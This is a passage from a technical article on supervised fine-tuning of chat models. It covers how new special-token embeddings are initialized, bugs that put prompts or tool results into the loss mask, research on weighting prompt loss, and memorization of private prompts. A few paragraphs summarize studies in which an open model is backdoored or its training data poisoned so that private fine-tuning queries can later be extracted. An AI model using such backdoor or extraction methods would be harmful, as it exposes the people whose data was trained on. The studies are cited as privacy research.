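| Mean of the new token's component tokens | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| Component mean, embeddings rescaled | 7.37 | 2.75 |
| Component mean, both tables rescaled | 17.62 | 2.91 |

The component mean initializes a new word's embedding by averaging the embeddings of the pieces into which the old tokenizer would have split it. Averaging shortens vectors. Restoring their usual length helped in the embedding table but initially did great damage in the output table, where longer rows produce more extreme scores. The best variant also gave longer pieces more weight in the output table and reached 2.72. The loss before training was a poor predictor of the loss after training, since the neural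 network started with a higher loss than the Hindi mean but soon overtook it.

These results only partly apply to chat markers. The pieces of a Hindi word are often related to its meaning, while the written name of a marker splits into punctuation and fragments that have little to do with ending a turn. The 50 steps also covered about 420 million tokens, more than many fine-tuning runs use in total. With longer training, the best method's lead over the default on a Hindi knowledge test shrank from 25 points after 500 steps to 6 points after 3,500.

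Another drawback of the overall mean is that it gives all new tokens almost the same vector. In *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning didn't fully separate these embeddings in models that recommend items by generating ID tokens. They got better results by first freezing the model and training only the new rows on pairs of descriptions and IDs. On a recruitment dataset, this raised precision among the top five candidates by 22% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. But their method added 16,000 training steps, so the better starting rows may not explain the whole gain.

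The default initialization can also make training unstable. The privacy paper reports that gradients exploded with it during full fine-tuning, and that training was stable after copying the EOS token's embedding instead. The paper doesn't identify the cause.

### Remedies and their costs

The most thorough remedy is to train both tables. In Llama 3 8B, each row has 4,096 numbers, so the tables hold about 1.05 billion trainable values, of which the three chat markers account for only 24,576. Han recommends a learning rate 5 to 10 times lower for the tables than for the other trained weights. Training whole tables also changes the rows of every other token, and there is little reason to do that with a small dataset.

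PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods, can train only chosen rows of the embedding table. *Trainable Tokens* estimates that this saves about 4 GiB of GPU memory on Gemma 2 2B compared with training the full table. Applying LoRA to the table needs about as much memory as training only the chosen rows, but it may change tokens the developer wanted to leave alone. According to the documentation, training chosen rows may not yet fully work with FSDP and DeepSpeed, two common systems for training on several GPUs.

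If the model uses one table for both its input embeddings and its output weights, the developer also has to keep the two tied during training. Sabr Research's *How to Train Custom Tokens with LoRA (Fixing Untrained Embeddings)* explains that PEFT can split a shared table when training the full table, and that the option `ensure_weight_tying` prevents this. If the table is split and only the embedding copy is trained, the model learns to process the marker in its input but not to generate it.

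Replacing the rows without training them takes almost no compute. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a modified copy of the base model, sets the rows for the three chat markers to the mean in both tables. This addresses the NaN gradients, but the limit on frozen output rows still applies. *Meta-Llama-3-8B-InitializedEmbeds* copies the special-token embeddings from Meta's chat version. If the copied rows include those in the output table, they avoid the limit because they aren't averages of other rows. However, they come from a model with different inner weights, and the page for *InitializedEmbeds* gives no test results.

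A special token's initial embedding matters less when the whole model is trained for a long time. Siri, in *From Base to Reasoning Model*, renamed unused special tokens in Llama 3.2 1B as ChatML markers and trained the model on about 140 billion tokens before SFT. After SFT, its IFEval score rose from about 0.15 to 0.46. Few developers who choose LoRA can afford that much training.

The simplest solution is to build the template from tokens whose embeddings were trained during pretraining, such as the words "User:" and "Assistant:" with the base model's own EOS token after each reply. The input and output embedding tables can then stay frozen. However, a user can type the same words inside a message, which makes the boundary between speakers less certain.

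Developers of base models can also train the markers in advance. Qwen did this for the Qwen3.5 base model so that users could fine-tune it with LoRA and the official template without training the embeddings. Skipping embedding training would be a mistake with Qwen2.5's base models, even though their template uses the same two markers.

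## Loss masks that select the wrong tokens

Qwen3.5's official template suits LoRA, but it doesn't mark which tokens the assistant wrote. The training program needs those marks to build the loss mask. If the mask is wrong, the model may learn to write the user's questions, or learn nothing, even when the text and special tokens are correct.

A training program can find the assistant's tokens in three main ways. The dataset can store the prompt and the completion in separate fields, the program can search the token sequence for a marker that comes before each reply, or the template can mark the replies as it formats them. Some training runs use none of these.

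### Masking only the padding

The simplest collators mask only the padding, so the model trains on everything else. This is correct for plain text, but developers sometimes expect the collator to identify the answer automatically.

In *SFTTrainer loss function and formatting_func*, Jerome describes training a model to predict from a drug molecule's written formula whether the drug would block a protein that helps coordinate the heartbeat. Each correct answer was "(A)" or "(B)". Jerome joined each question and answer with a formatting function and assumed that the trainer would mask the question. But according to Hugging Face, a formatting function converts the dataset to plain text, and the trainer computes the loss on all of it. The loss fell, but the finished model gave the same answer every time.

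Someone who replied estimated that the question took up about 150 tokens and the answer three to five, so the answer made up only 2% to 3% of the supervised tokens. Most of the question was identical in every example, so the model could lower its loss by memorizing the instructions. The mask may not have been the only problem, because the model still always gave the same answer after Jerome moved the prompts and answers into separate fields and trained for 250 passes over about 700 examples. Overfitting could explain that result even if the mask was correct.

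Storing the data as a list of messages doesn't create a mask, because the trainer uses the roles only to apply the template (forum thread *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*). Similarly, if developers tokenize the data themselves and supply neither labels nor a mask, Hugging Face's trainer copies all the token IDs as labels by default.

The forum post *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data...* calls training on whole transcripts "by far, the most common mistake" in empirical alignment research. The writer sees this mistake in almost every project they supervise. This is one supervisor's experience, but it suggests that even researchers often overlook that training on the whole transcript is the default. Training on the prompt isn't always harmful, but it should be a deliberate choice.

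### Separate prompt and completion fields

If the dataset already separates the prompt from the completion, the program only has to count the prompt's tokens.

```
prompt_ids = tokenize(prompt)
all_ids    = tokenize(prompt + completion)
n          = length(prompt_ids)
mask       = n zeros, then a one for each remaining token
```

This assumes that the prompt is tokenized the same way by itself as at the start of the whole text. A misplaced space can break that assumption. Hugging Face's documentation has an example with the prompt "The sky is" and the completion " blue.", which starts with a space. The table shows what happens if the developer moves that space to the end of the prompt and the tokenizer stores a word together with the space before it.

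| Prompt | Completion | Tokens in prompt | Tokens in whole text | Supervised tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The sky is" | " blue." | 3 | 5 | " blue" and "." |
| "The sky is " | "blue." | 4 | 5 | "." |

In the second row, the prompt's last token is a lone space. When the tokenizer processes the whole text, that space becomes part of the token " blue". The program still masks four tokens, including " blue", so the model trains only on the full stop.

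A long prompt can leave an example with no tokens to train on. By default, Hugging Face's trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 200, only 24 answer tokens remain. If the prompt has 1,024 tokens or more, the example has no supervised tokens.

In a longer conversation, everything before the final reply usually goes into the prompt field. The model then trains only on the final reply, which wastes much of the data if the developer wanted to train on every reply. The forum post suggests making a separate example for each reply, or keeping one example and computing the loss on all the replies.

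### Searching for a marker

Another method is to render the whole conversation first and then look for the assistant header in the tokens.

```
marker = tokenize(assistant_header)
i      = end of the last place where marker occurs in all_ids
mask   = i zeros, then a one for each remaining token
```

The search for the header fails if the tokenizer splits the header differently inside the conversation than on its own. Hugging Face's older guide *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer* shows this for Llama 2 with the header "### Assistant:".

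| Where the tokenizer finds the heading | Token IDs |
|---|---|
| By itself | 835, 4007, 22137, 29901 |
| After a line break in a conversation | 2277, 29937, 4007, 22137, 29901 |

Llama 2's tokenizer treats a text as if it began with a space, so it encodes "###" at the start of a text as a single token that includes the space. After a line break, it encodes "###" as two tokens. The guide recommends encoding the heading with a line break before it and removing the extra tokens from the start.

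The text after the marker can also change how the marker is tokenized. A user in *Tokenizers might cause a potential failure in TRL’s DataCollatorForCompletionOnlyLM* found that the last one or two tokens of an assistant tag changed when a colon followed the tag. The tag was ordinary text, so the tokenizer could merge its last characters with the colon.

Special tokens don't merge with their neighbors, but a header usually also contains ordinary tokens, which can. In the fourteen-token example, the assistant header is 151644, 77091, 198, where 198 is a line break. If the reply starts with a line break, Qwen's tokenizer merges the two line breaks into a single token, 271, and the search for 198 finds nothing.

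According to the guide, a failed search raises an error. Some versions of the library instead printed a warning, which is easy to miss in a long log, and left the example out of the loss. If only a few examples are affected, the run continues with less data than the developer thinks.

Even when the search succeeds, the code above can train on too few tokens. It uses the last header, so in a conversation with five replies it masks the first four. To include earlier replies, the program must find where each one ends.

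### Tool results in the loss

Older versions of TRL offered a second kind of search for longer conversations. The developer supplied a user marker and an assistant marker, and TRL masked everything from each user marker to the next assistant marker. This works if the user and assistant alternate, but tool results can appear between two assistant messages without a user marker, which leaves them unmasked.

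shanghongsim (2026), in *Extend DataCollatorForCompletionOnlyLM to support correct tool result masking*, found this fault in Oumi, a training library that had adopted TRL's code. The test conversation has four parts: a question about the weather in Paris, a call to a weather tool, the tool's result and a final answer. The table shows the masks from both searches and from the proposed correction.

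| Part | Intended mask | Last assistant marker | User and assistant markers | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool's result | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With Llama's templates, searching for both markers trains the model to predict tool results. Qwen's template puts tool results in user turns, so they happen to be masked correctly, and a developer who tested the code only on Qwen would not see the error.

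The proposed correction starts with a mask of zeros, then puts ones from each assistant marker to the next end-of-turn token, regardless of what comes between the assistant's messages. The program finds the markers by rendering a test conversation with known text, so developers don't have to type them.

Reviewers said that the gpt-oss models, which mark boundaries within a reply in an unusual way, could still cause problems, and that a system message might change the markers the program detects. One reviewer asked about turns that begin with line breaks, which had previously broken tokenization and caused the company's software to skip records.

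Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends setting an agent's loss mask to one for what the model wrote, including its reasoning, tool calls and final answers, and to zero for system and user messages, tool results and web page contents.

According to Verma, a model trained to predict tool results learns to make them up. A web agent might invent the contents of a page or a confirmation screen instead of calling the tool. Verma argues this from the training objective and does not compare models trained with and without the fault. The risk also depends on how the software runs the model. If the model ends each tool call with an end-of-turn token and the software stops generation there, the model can't write that call's result. It can if generation continues past the token, and it can also include invented results in an answer without making a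 call.

Tool results can dominate the loss as well. Verma considers an agent dataset in which 90% of the tokens come from the environment. If the mask includes them, nine out of ten loss terms train the model to predict text such as web pages and search results, which the application will supply anyway.

Verma recommends recording the source of each piece of text (the model, the user or a tool) while building the conversation, when that information is still available. This avoids searching for boundaries later.

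### Generation markers in the template

A template has access to each message's role when it renders the message, so it can also record which text belongs to the assistant. In Hugging Face's software, the template's author puts the keyword `generation` before that text and `endgeneration` after it. These markers don't appear in the rendered conversation. The following pseudocode shows what they do.

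```
for each message:
    if the role is assistant:
        write(assistant_header)
        start = length(text)            # generation
        write(content + end_of_turn)
        stop  = length(text)            # endgeneration
        save the span from start to stop
    else:
        write(header + content + end_of_turn)

mask = one for each token in a saved span, zero for the rest
```

This handles several replies and tool results without searching, but the mask is only as good as the placement of the markers.

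An example template in Hugging Face's Smol Training Playbook puts the assistant header inside the markers. TRL's templates for Gemma and LFM2 keep it outside because, as Hugging Face explains, the header is part of the prompt and the model doesn't generate it. Here is how the playbook and LFM2 placements would apply to the fourteen-token example.

| Rows | Tokens | Header inside (playbook) | Header outside (LFM2) |
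|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | user's message | 0 | 0 |
| 8–10 | assistant header | 1 | 0 |
| 11–12 | reply | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | end-of-turn marker | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | line break | 1 | 1 |
| | **Supervised tokens** | **7** | **4** |

Including the assistant header in the loss probably does little harm. Its tokens are the same in every example, so the model soon predicts them almost perfectly and their gradients become small. Including it may help if an application omits the header, since the model has learned to write it. But a model that runs past the end of its reply would be more likely to start another assistant turn, because assistant headers are the only ones it has been trained to write.

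The placement changes the reported loss. Suppose the model gives the two reply tokens and the end-of-turn marker probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, as in the earlier calculation, and predicts the header and line break perfectly. The same model then has a loss of 0.33 with the header inside and 0.58 with it outside. The gap shrinks as replies get longer.

The playbook's printed example contains another unintended token. Of the conversation's 46 tokens, 28 are supervised, including four before the reply. Three of these four are the header, and the other is a run of spaces from the indentation in the template's code. The model is therefore trained to write spaces before the header. Jinja has a setting to remove such whitespace, but the template's author has to use it in the right places.

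If a template has no generation markers, the program saves no spans and the whole mask is zero, unless the training software repairs the template or raises an error. Verma describes this problem with Qwen3.5, whose official template lacks the markers.

TRL's patched templates contain the markers, and Hugging Face lists Qwen3.5 among the supported models. But TRL identifies a model by comparing its template with stored copies of the originals, so developers who have edited the template may have to add the markers by hand. Developers who use another training program may also have to do this.

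### What an all-zero mask does

Some TRL versions raise an exception when the template has no markers, according to Verma, while in other cases the run continues with an empty mask. What happens then follows from the loss formula. Without any supervised tokens, its numerator and denominator are both zero, so the loss is

0 / 0

If the loss mask excludes every token, the mean loss is zero divided by zero, which gives NaN in floating-point arithmetic. PyTorch's standard loss function gives every ignored position a gradient of zero, so the NaN loss doesn't normally change the weights. Weight decay could still change them, but Hugging Face's trainer leaves it off by default. The run then finishes and saves a copy of the model it started with. In software that computes the loss differently, the NaN may spread into the weights and destroy the model, which is easy to notice.

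| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The program checks for markers or an empty mask | exception |
| No token in the batch is supervised | NaN loss, usually no change to the weights |
| The same, but the program avoids dividing by zero | loss of 0, no change to the weights |
| Only some examples in the batch have empty masks | normal loss, but those examples teach nothing |

The training log may not show the NaN. The `logging_nan_inf_filter` option in Hugging Face's trainer, on by default, replaces NaN losses with the average of the other recent losses. If every step gives NaN, there is nothing to average and the log shows a loss of zero. If only a few batches are empty, the log looks almost normal.

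Verma also says that the loss may fall during such a run. An all-zero mask can't cause this by itself, because it leaves no gradient to lower the prediction loss. If the loss falls steadily, it probably still includes at least some tokens. For example, the program may have ignored the mask and trained on the whole conversation.

### Comparing successive renders

A program can also build a mask without generation markers by rendering the conversation one message at a time and treating the text each new message adds as that message's text.

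```
previous = 0
for k = 1 to number of messages:
    current = length(tokenize(render(first k messages)))
    if the assistant wrote message k:
        set the mask to one from previous + 1 to current
    previous = current
```

*Verification & correctness*, from the documentation for the chat-template library Chat Bricks, warns that this method silently produces wrong masks if the template changes earlier messages. It cites Qwen3 as a known example, because its template deletes old reasoning when the user sends a new message.

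Suppose each question has 10 tokens and each assistant message has 70, including 50 reasoning tokens. The conversation then has the following lengths.

| Messages rendered | Total tokens | Positions the program gives a one |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 10 | none |
| First question and reply | 80 | 11–80 |
| Second question added | 40 | none |
| Second reply added | 110 | 41–110 |

When the second question is added, the template removes the reasoning from the first reply. In the final text, the first reply takes up only positions 11 to 30, and the second question takes up positions 31 to 40. But the program has already put ones at positions 11 to 80, so the model also trains on the user's second question. Checking the mask's length or whether it has plenty of ones would not catch the error, because both are as expected.

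Chat Bricks still uses this method for many models because most templates have no generation markers. It has a separate, hand-written renderer for Qwen3. A template that never changes earlier messages, such as TRL's patched one for Qwen3, also avoids the error.

### Models that also process images

Images make masks harder to build because a template may write a single placeholder for an image, and the processing software later expands that placeholder into many tokens. If the program calculated the mask before this expansion and one placeholder becomes 256 tokens, every later part of the mask is 255 positions too early.

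Some software doesn't attempt to mask such conversations correctly. Users have reported that Transformers returned all-zero assistant masks for multimodal input and that TRL also trained on the user's text. In *MedGemma finetuning*, a user asks why a notebook for Google's medical model MedGemma masks only the image tokens. The reply says the notebook follows the trainer's default of training on both prompts and answers. Because the notebook uses custom labels, a reader could easily think it trains only on the answers.

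TRL has raised an error when assistant-only loss is enabled for models that process images, and this can also stop a text-only run. In *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a user got the error while fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B-Base without any images, even though they had added generation markers to the template. They had passed the tokenizer only to the collator, so the trainer had loaded the multimodal processor by default. Another forum user, John6666, suggested passing the text tokenizer directly to the trainer, which removed the error.

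The refusal is inconvenient but safer than training with the wrong mask. John6666 recommended checking the labels even after applying the workaround, and suggested separate prompt and completion fields as a more reliable option for text-only data.

### Dividing by the number of supervised tokens

Even with a correct mask, the program has to divide the total loss by the number of supervised tokens in the whole batch. This matters with gradient accumulation, where the program processes a batch too large for the GPU's memory in parts and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. Suppose one part has 10 supervised tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 90 with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1. If the program averages the two parts equally, it gets 1.5, and each token in the first part has nine times as much influence as each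 token in the second. Hugging Face's trainer had this error until a fix in October 2024. It now passes the loss function the number of items in the whole accumulated batch, and by default it also averages over tokens across GPUs. A custom loss function still has to use that number, because averaging within each part reintroduces the error.

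## What training on the prompt does to a model

If the loss mask fails to exclude the prompt, the model learns to predict the user's words as well as the assistant's. Some researchers deliberately train models this way and recommend it. The calculation is the same whether or not it is intended, so computing loss on all tokens is an error only when the developer believed the mask covered the prompt.

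Wrongly believing that the prompt was masked can matter even if the model performs well. A developer who thinks a model never trained on customers' questions may release it without checking whether it repeats them. A researcher may credit a result to the wrong cause. *MathShikkha* (2026) compares small models trained only on the answers to Bangla maths problems with models trained on worked solutions, and uses the same response-only mask for both. If the masks had differed, the experiment couldn't have separated their effect from that of the worked solutions.

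The usual advice for ordinary chat models is to mask the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that computing loss on the prompt wastes gradient signal and can make a model memorize prompts instead of learning to respond to them. Diffusion language models are a partial exception because their design lets them fill in missing parts of a prompt. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that response-only fine-tuning never trains this ability. iLLaDA, described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), is trained to fill in both prompts and replies during fine-tuning.

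### Prompt loss weights

A developer can also include the prompt at a reduced weight. Suppose a prompt has P tokens with an average loss of Lₚ, and its reply has R tokens with an average loss of Lᵣ. With a prompt loss weight of w, training minimizes

w · P · Lₚ + R · Lᵣ

usually divided by a number of tokens. Setting w to 0 gives response-only loss, and setting it to 1 gives all-token loss. The prompt's share of the total weight is

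wP / (wP + R)

The same w can therefore have very different effects on different datasets. LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, averages 42 tokens per prompt and 443 per reply, so all-token loss gives the prompt 9% of the weight. Less MMLU Chat, a set with very short answers, averages 217 tokens per prompt and 8 per reply, so the prompt gets 96%.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let users set the weight of the loss on prompt tokens, with a default of 0.01. OpenAI said the setting could stabilize training on short replies. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?*, found no published test of this claim and ran their own. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten weights, two Llama base models and three versions of the Alpaca dataset, and scored them on 13 benchmarks.

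In two of the datasets, the replies were about three and eight times as long as the prompts, and the weight on prompt tokens had no significant effect. In the third, the prompts were about twelve times as long as the replies, and scores rose with the weight and then fell, with a fitted peak at about 0.24. Because the prompts were so long, they still received about 75% of the total weight at that peak. Choosing a good weight improved multiple-choice and short-answer scores by less than 2 percentage points, but scores on the two long-answer tests by around 20.

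The 20-point gain is weak evidence about ordinary prompts because Huerta-Enochian and Ko built the third dataset by reversing examples whose answers were longer than their prompts. The model read the assistant's answer and had to predict the question. Prompt loss on this data trains the model to write long assistant-style answers, which is what the long-answer tests reward. Accidentally training on real users' questions does not teach this. On two other datasets in their natural order, scores seemed to rise only weakly with the prompt-loss weight. They also ran each configuration with only one random seed.

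### Gains on ordinary instruction data

*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested prompt loss on data in its natural order. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets, once with response-only loss and once with loss on both the prompt and the reply. The table shows the average score on 18 standard tasks and the win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0, in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

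| Dataset | Examples | Prompt's share of tokens | Standard tasks, response-only | Standard tasks, with prompt | AlpacaEval, response-only | AlpacaEval, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 9% | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1 | 32.9 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 23% | 45.5 | 48.0 | 21.5 | 30.8 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 36% | 45.3 | 47.5 | 16.3 | 19.5 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 39% | 46.6 | 49.0 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
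| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 77% | 48.3 | 49.2 | 36.2 | 44.2 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 85% | 48.2 | 48.7 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 96% | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4 | 9.8 |

Prompt loss raised the average score on the standard tasks for every dataset and the win rate for every dataset except LIMA. The base model scored 49.3 on the standard tasks, so prompt loss mostly preserved abilities that response-only training would have damaged. In a category covering truthfulness, toxic text and ethics, prompt loss raised the score for four datasets and lowered it for three.

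Shi and colleagues conclude that prompt loss helps most when prompts are long compared with replies, or when there are few examples. In their tests on subsets of the Tülu V2 dataset with prompts about ten times as long as replies, the benefit grew as the subsets got smaller.

The table only partly supports the rule about length, so a developer can't predict the benefit from length alone. The win rate for Less MMLU Chat more than doubled, but the model still lost over 90% of its comparisons. The largest AlpacaEval gain in points came from Dolly 9k, whose prompts are much shorter than its replies. The three largest gains on the standard tasks also came from datasets with relatively short prompts.

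### A search over 525 models

In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) gave prompts and replies separate weights in the loss. They fine-tuned five base models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets, trying 35 combinations of weights for each model–dataset pair. They then scored the resulting 525 models on five benchmarks.

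Ordinary response-only loss did not have the best average score in any of the 15 pairs, and all-token loss with full weights had it in only one. The best combination for each pair beat response-only loss by a relative average of 6.55%.

This is weaker evidence against masking than it appears. If the weights had no effect, any given combination would still have about a 65% chance of not coming first in any of the 15 pairs. The best of 35 noisy scores also usually beats one chosen in advance, so some of the 6.55% comes from picking the best score.

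Results on individual benchmarks give some support to masking. Chatterjee and colleagues stress that the best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, but it was zero in the other 32. Chance alone would produce about 11 such cases, because only 5 of the 35 weightings set the prompt weight to zero. Those five weightings apply the same loss multiplied by different constants, so when one of them beats ordinary response-only loss, the prompt can't be the reason.

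Some of the gains are too large to dismiss easily. Mistral-7B's average after training on a cleaned version of Alpaca rose from 53.2 to 64.0 with a prompt weight of 0.6 and a reply weight of 0.4. Chatterjee and colleagues also trained all the models further on pairs of better and worse replies. The weightings that had been best before this stage still led by an average of 2.44% after it. That is probably a fairer estimate of the benefit than 6.55%, although it comes from the same benchmarks.

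Hugging Face got the opposite result with SmolLM3. Masking the user's messages improved most scores, though by no more than a few points, and had the largest effect on IFEval, the instruction-following test. Hugging Face suggests that the model trained with masking was less inclined to restate the prompt and so followed the prompt's constraints more closely. In Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments, however, IFEval was the benchmark that favoured prompt loss most, with an average best weight of 0.48.

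### Regularization or wasted effort

There are two main explanations for what prompt loss does. One is that it acts as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. If replies are short and examples are few, a model can lower its response-only loss by memorizing the answers. Prompt loss also requires the model to predict ordinary text, much as it did in pretraining, so its weights can't specialize as completely in those answers.

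Shi and colleagues found direct evidence that training on the prompt reduces overfitting. After training on LIMA, the model with prompt loss had a higher loss on the training replies than the response-only model (1.45 compared with 1.37) but a lower loss on replies from Tülu V2 (1.17 compared with 1.32). On all seven datasets, models trained with prompt loss also gave answers to the training prompts that overlapped less with the original answers.

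Huerta-Enochian and Ko found signs of the same effect, but only at larger prompt-loss weights. Their models reproduced most of the short training replies at weights up to about 0.1, and copied less above that. Small weights instead kept the model's parameters closer to those of the base model. They also made the training loss less steady, so the stability that OpenAI had mentioned didn't explain the results.

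Whether prompt loss works better than other regularizers is less clear. Huerta-Enochian and Ko compared it with weight decay, dropout and two other methods. Prompt loss did best on a score that rescales each benchmark to its observed range, but the averages without rescaling were almost equal. For Llama 2, prompt loss averaged 0.537 and the alternatives averaged between 0.537 and 0.541.

The other explanation is that prompt loss trains the model on the wrong task. Hugging Face argues that training on every token teaches a model to autocomplete user queries instead of concentrating on good replies. An application supplies the user's message, so predicting it has no direct use.

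Both explanations can be right, because the benefit of prompt loss depends on how badly response-only training would overfit. LIMA has about a thousand examples, and Shi and colleagues trained on it for ten passes. The SmolLM3 team had much more data and usually tested its choices with a single pass. Prompt loss probably had little overfitting to prevent in its model, so the harm from imitating users may have been easier to see. This is a guess, because no experiment here varies the amount of overfitting while holding the model and benchmarks fixed.

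### Learning to write the user's messages

Chatterjee and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed the probability models assign to the prompts. Response-only training lowered this probability in all three models, compared with their base versions. The best weighted loss raised it in the Llama and Gemma models. For Mistral, the best weighting gave the prompt no weight, and the probability barely changed.

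Training on prompts alone, with no loss on the replies, also raised several scores above the base model's. With the large Tülu V2 dataset, every score except AlpacaEval improved. With the two smaller datasets, the gains were mainly on IFEval. A model can therefore learn something about following instructions just by learning to predict them.

An accidental all-token loss teaches more of the chat format than Shi and colleagues' method, because they left template tokens out of the loss. In the fourteen-token example, their method would train only on the user's words and the tokens already in the loss, while a broken mask would usually add the role names and turn-opening markers. In longer conversations, a broken mask would also train the model to follow its own end-of-turn token with a user header and a new question. Shi and colleagues' results don't show whether this extra training does any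 harm.

Users rarely see this ability because the software stops generating at the end-of-turn token. If it fails to stop, a model trained on every token can readily continue as the user. Anyone who controls the raw input can also elicit this behavior by giving the model only an opening user header.

Response-only training doesn't remove a model's ability to write user turns. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct only the start of a user turn, and it wrote a plausible question about an error in some Python code. They collected about 930,000 conversations from the OLMo 2 models in this way and trained a new 7B model on them. On most benchmarks, the new model performed about as well as one trained on the original data, but it scored 0.50 on instruction following, compared with 0.66 for the other model.

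### Memorizing prompts

Training on prompts can also make a model reveal them. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) show why the mask matters. They fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on bank customers' questions, with the prompts masked, and added some examples with invented customer names and four-digit codes. The reply in these examples always contained the code and counted toward the loss. They left the code in the prompt in some runs and removed it in others.

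They then hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. If the true code has rank r, its exposure is

log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, and one in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1.

When the code was visible in the prompt, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after the code had appeared 64 times in training. The model had learned to copy the code from the prompt, and when the test prompt contained a different code, it copied that one. Without the code in the prompt, the model could predict it only by memorizing it, and the median reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

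All-token loss also trains the model to predict details in the prompt, such as a customer's code or address. The first time such a detail appears, there is usually nothing earlier in the text to copy, so the model can lower its loss only by memorizing it. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test all-token loss.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a malicious developer who plants a backdoor in an open model before others fine-tune it. The developer could later recover the exact text of up to 76.3% of 5,000 private training queries in practical settings, and up to 94.9% in more ideal ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared all-token and response-only loss under a data-poisoning attack. Masking the prompts reduced near-verbatim recovery of training instructions in every configuration, but the poisoning still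 increased leakage of their meaning.

A model can reveal training prompts even if no one has tampered with it. Barbero and colleagues had OLMo 2 13B generate text after an opening user header. Many passages closely matched training examples in meaning, but very few matched nearly word for word. These matches were more likely when the model had seen similar examples in earlier training, where every token normally counts toward the loss.

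Barbero and colleagues also found copied training questions in the output of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly reward predicting the question. The probability the model assigned to some of these questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during training, through a mechanism the researchers couldn't explain. Recovering a prompt from a model therefore doesn't prove that a fine-tuning mask failed.

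Personal information can be at risk even when the expected answers don't contain it. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on German medical reports with names only in the inputs. They gave each model the text before a name and the name's first letter, and counted outputs that matched any name in the data. Fine-tuning raised the count from 9,112 to 13,920 for Llama 3.2 3B but lowered it from 8,379 to 7,564 for Llama 3.1 8B.

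Stopping training early may not prevent memorization. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) found that memorization rises sharply in the first few passes over the data, often before the model reaches its best validation score.

### When an accidental all-token loss matters

The experiments suggest that the effect of the accident depends mostly on the data.

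| Training data | Likely effect of training on the prompt |
|---|---|
| Long replies, short prompts | little change in quality |
| Few examples, short replies, varied natural prompts | possibly better, through less overfitting |
| Plenty of varied data with good replies | little change, or a few points lost |
| Short replies after long prompts full of unpredictable text | probably worse |
| Prompts with private or confidential text | higher risk of leaks, whatever the benchmark scores |

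The fourth row is an inference from the loss formula. Codes, chemical formulas and random identifiers keep producing large losses because the model cannot predict them from the preceding text, whereas it can learn instructions that are identical in every example. The drug-molecule dataset contained both kinds of text.

A developer who discovers after training that the loss included the prompts doesn't always have to discard the model. If the prompts were short, public and harmless, testing the model may be enough. If they contained private text, it is safer to correct the mask and retrain from the original weights, even if the model scores well on benchmarks. Harmful requests in the prompts are a separate problem, because the model has been trained to write them.

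## Why the loss curve looks normal

A developer who trains on prompts by accident rarely finds out from the loss curve. The loss starts at a plausible value, falls quickly and then levels off, as it does in a correct run. Most of the errors described in the earlier sections produce a curve with the same shape.

### What the loss measures

The loss function receives only the token IDs and the mask from the data pipeline, so it does not measure whether they match the conversation the developer meant to supply. Training lowers the loss on whatever text arrives, and the wrong text is usually about as easy to learn as the right text. A user's question is ordinary language, another model family's markers are a few fixed tokens, and a reply that has lost its system prompt is still fluent. As Wen and colleagues point out, a falling loss shows only that the model fits the supervised tokens it receives.

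A bug like SmolLM3's, which deletes information from the conversation, can change a model's character while barely raising its loss. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common personas, and a bug removes the system prompts that name them. The model can at best learn a mixture of the ten, which gives each reply at least a tenth of the probability that the right persona alone would give it. The loss of the whole reply therefore rises by at most ln 10, or 2.3, which averages 0.012 per token over a 200-token reply. The first few words usually reveal the persona, and the rest is then as predictable as it was with the system prompt.

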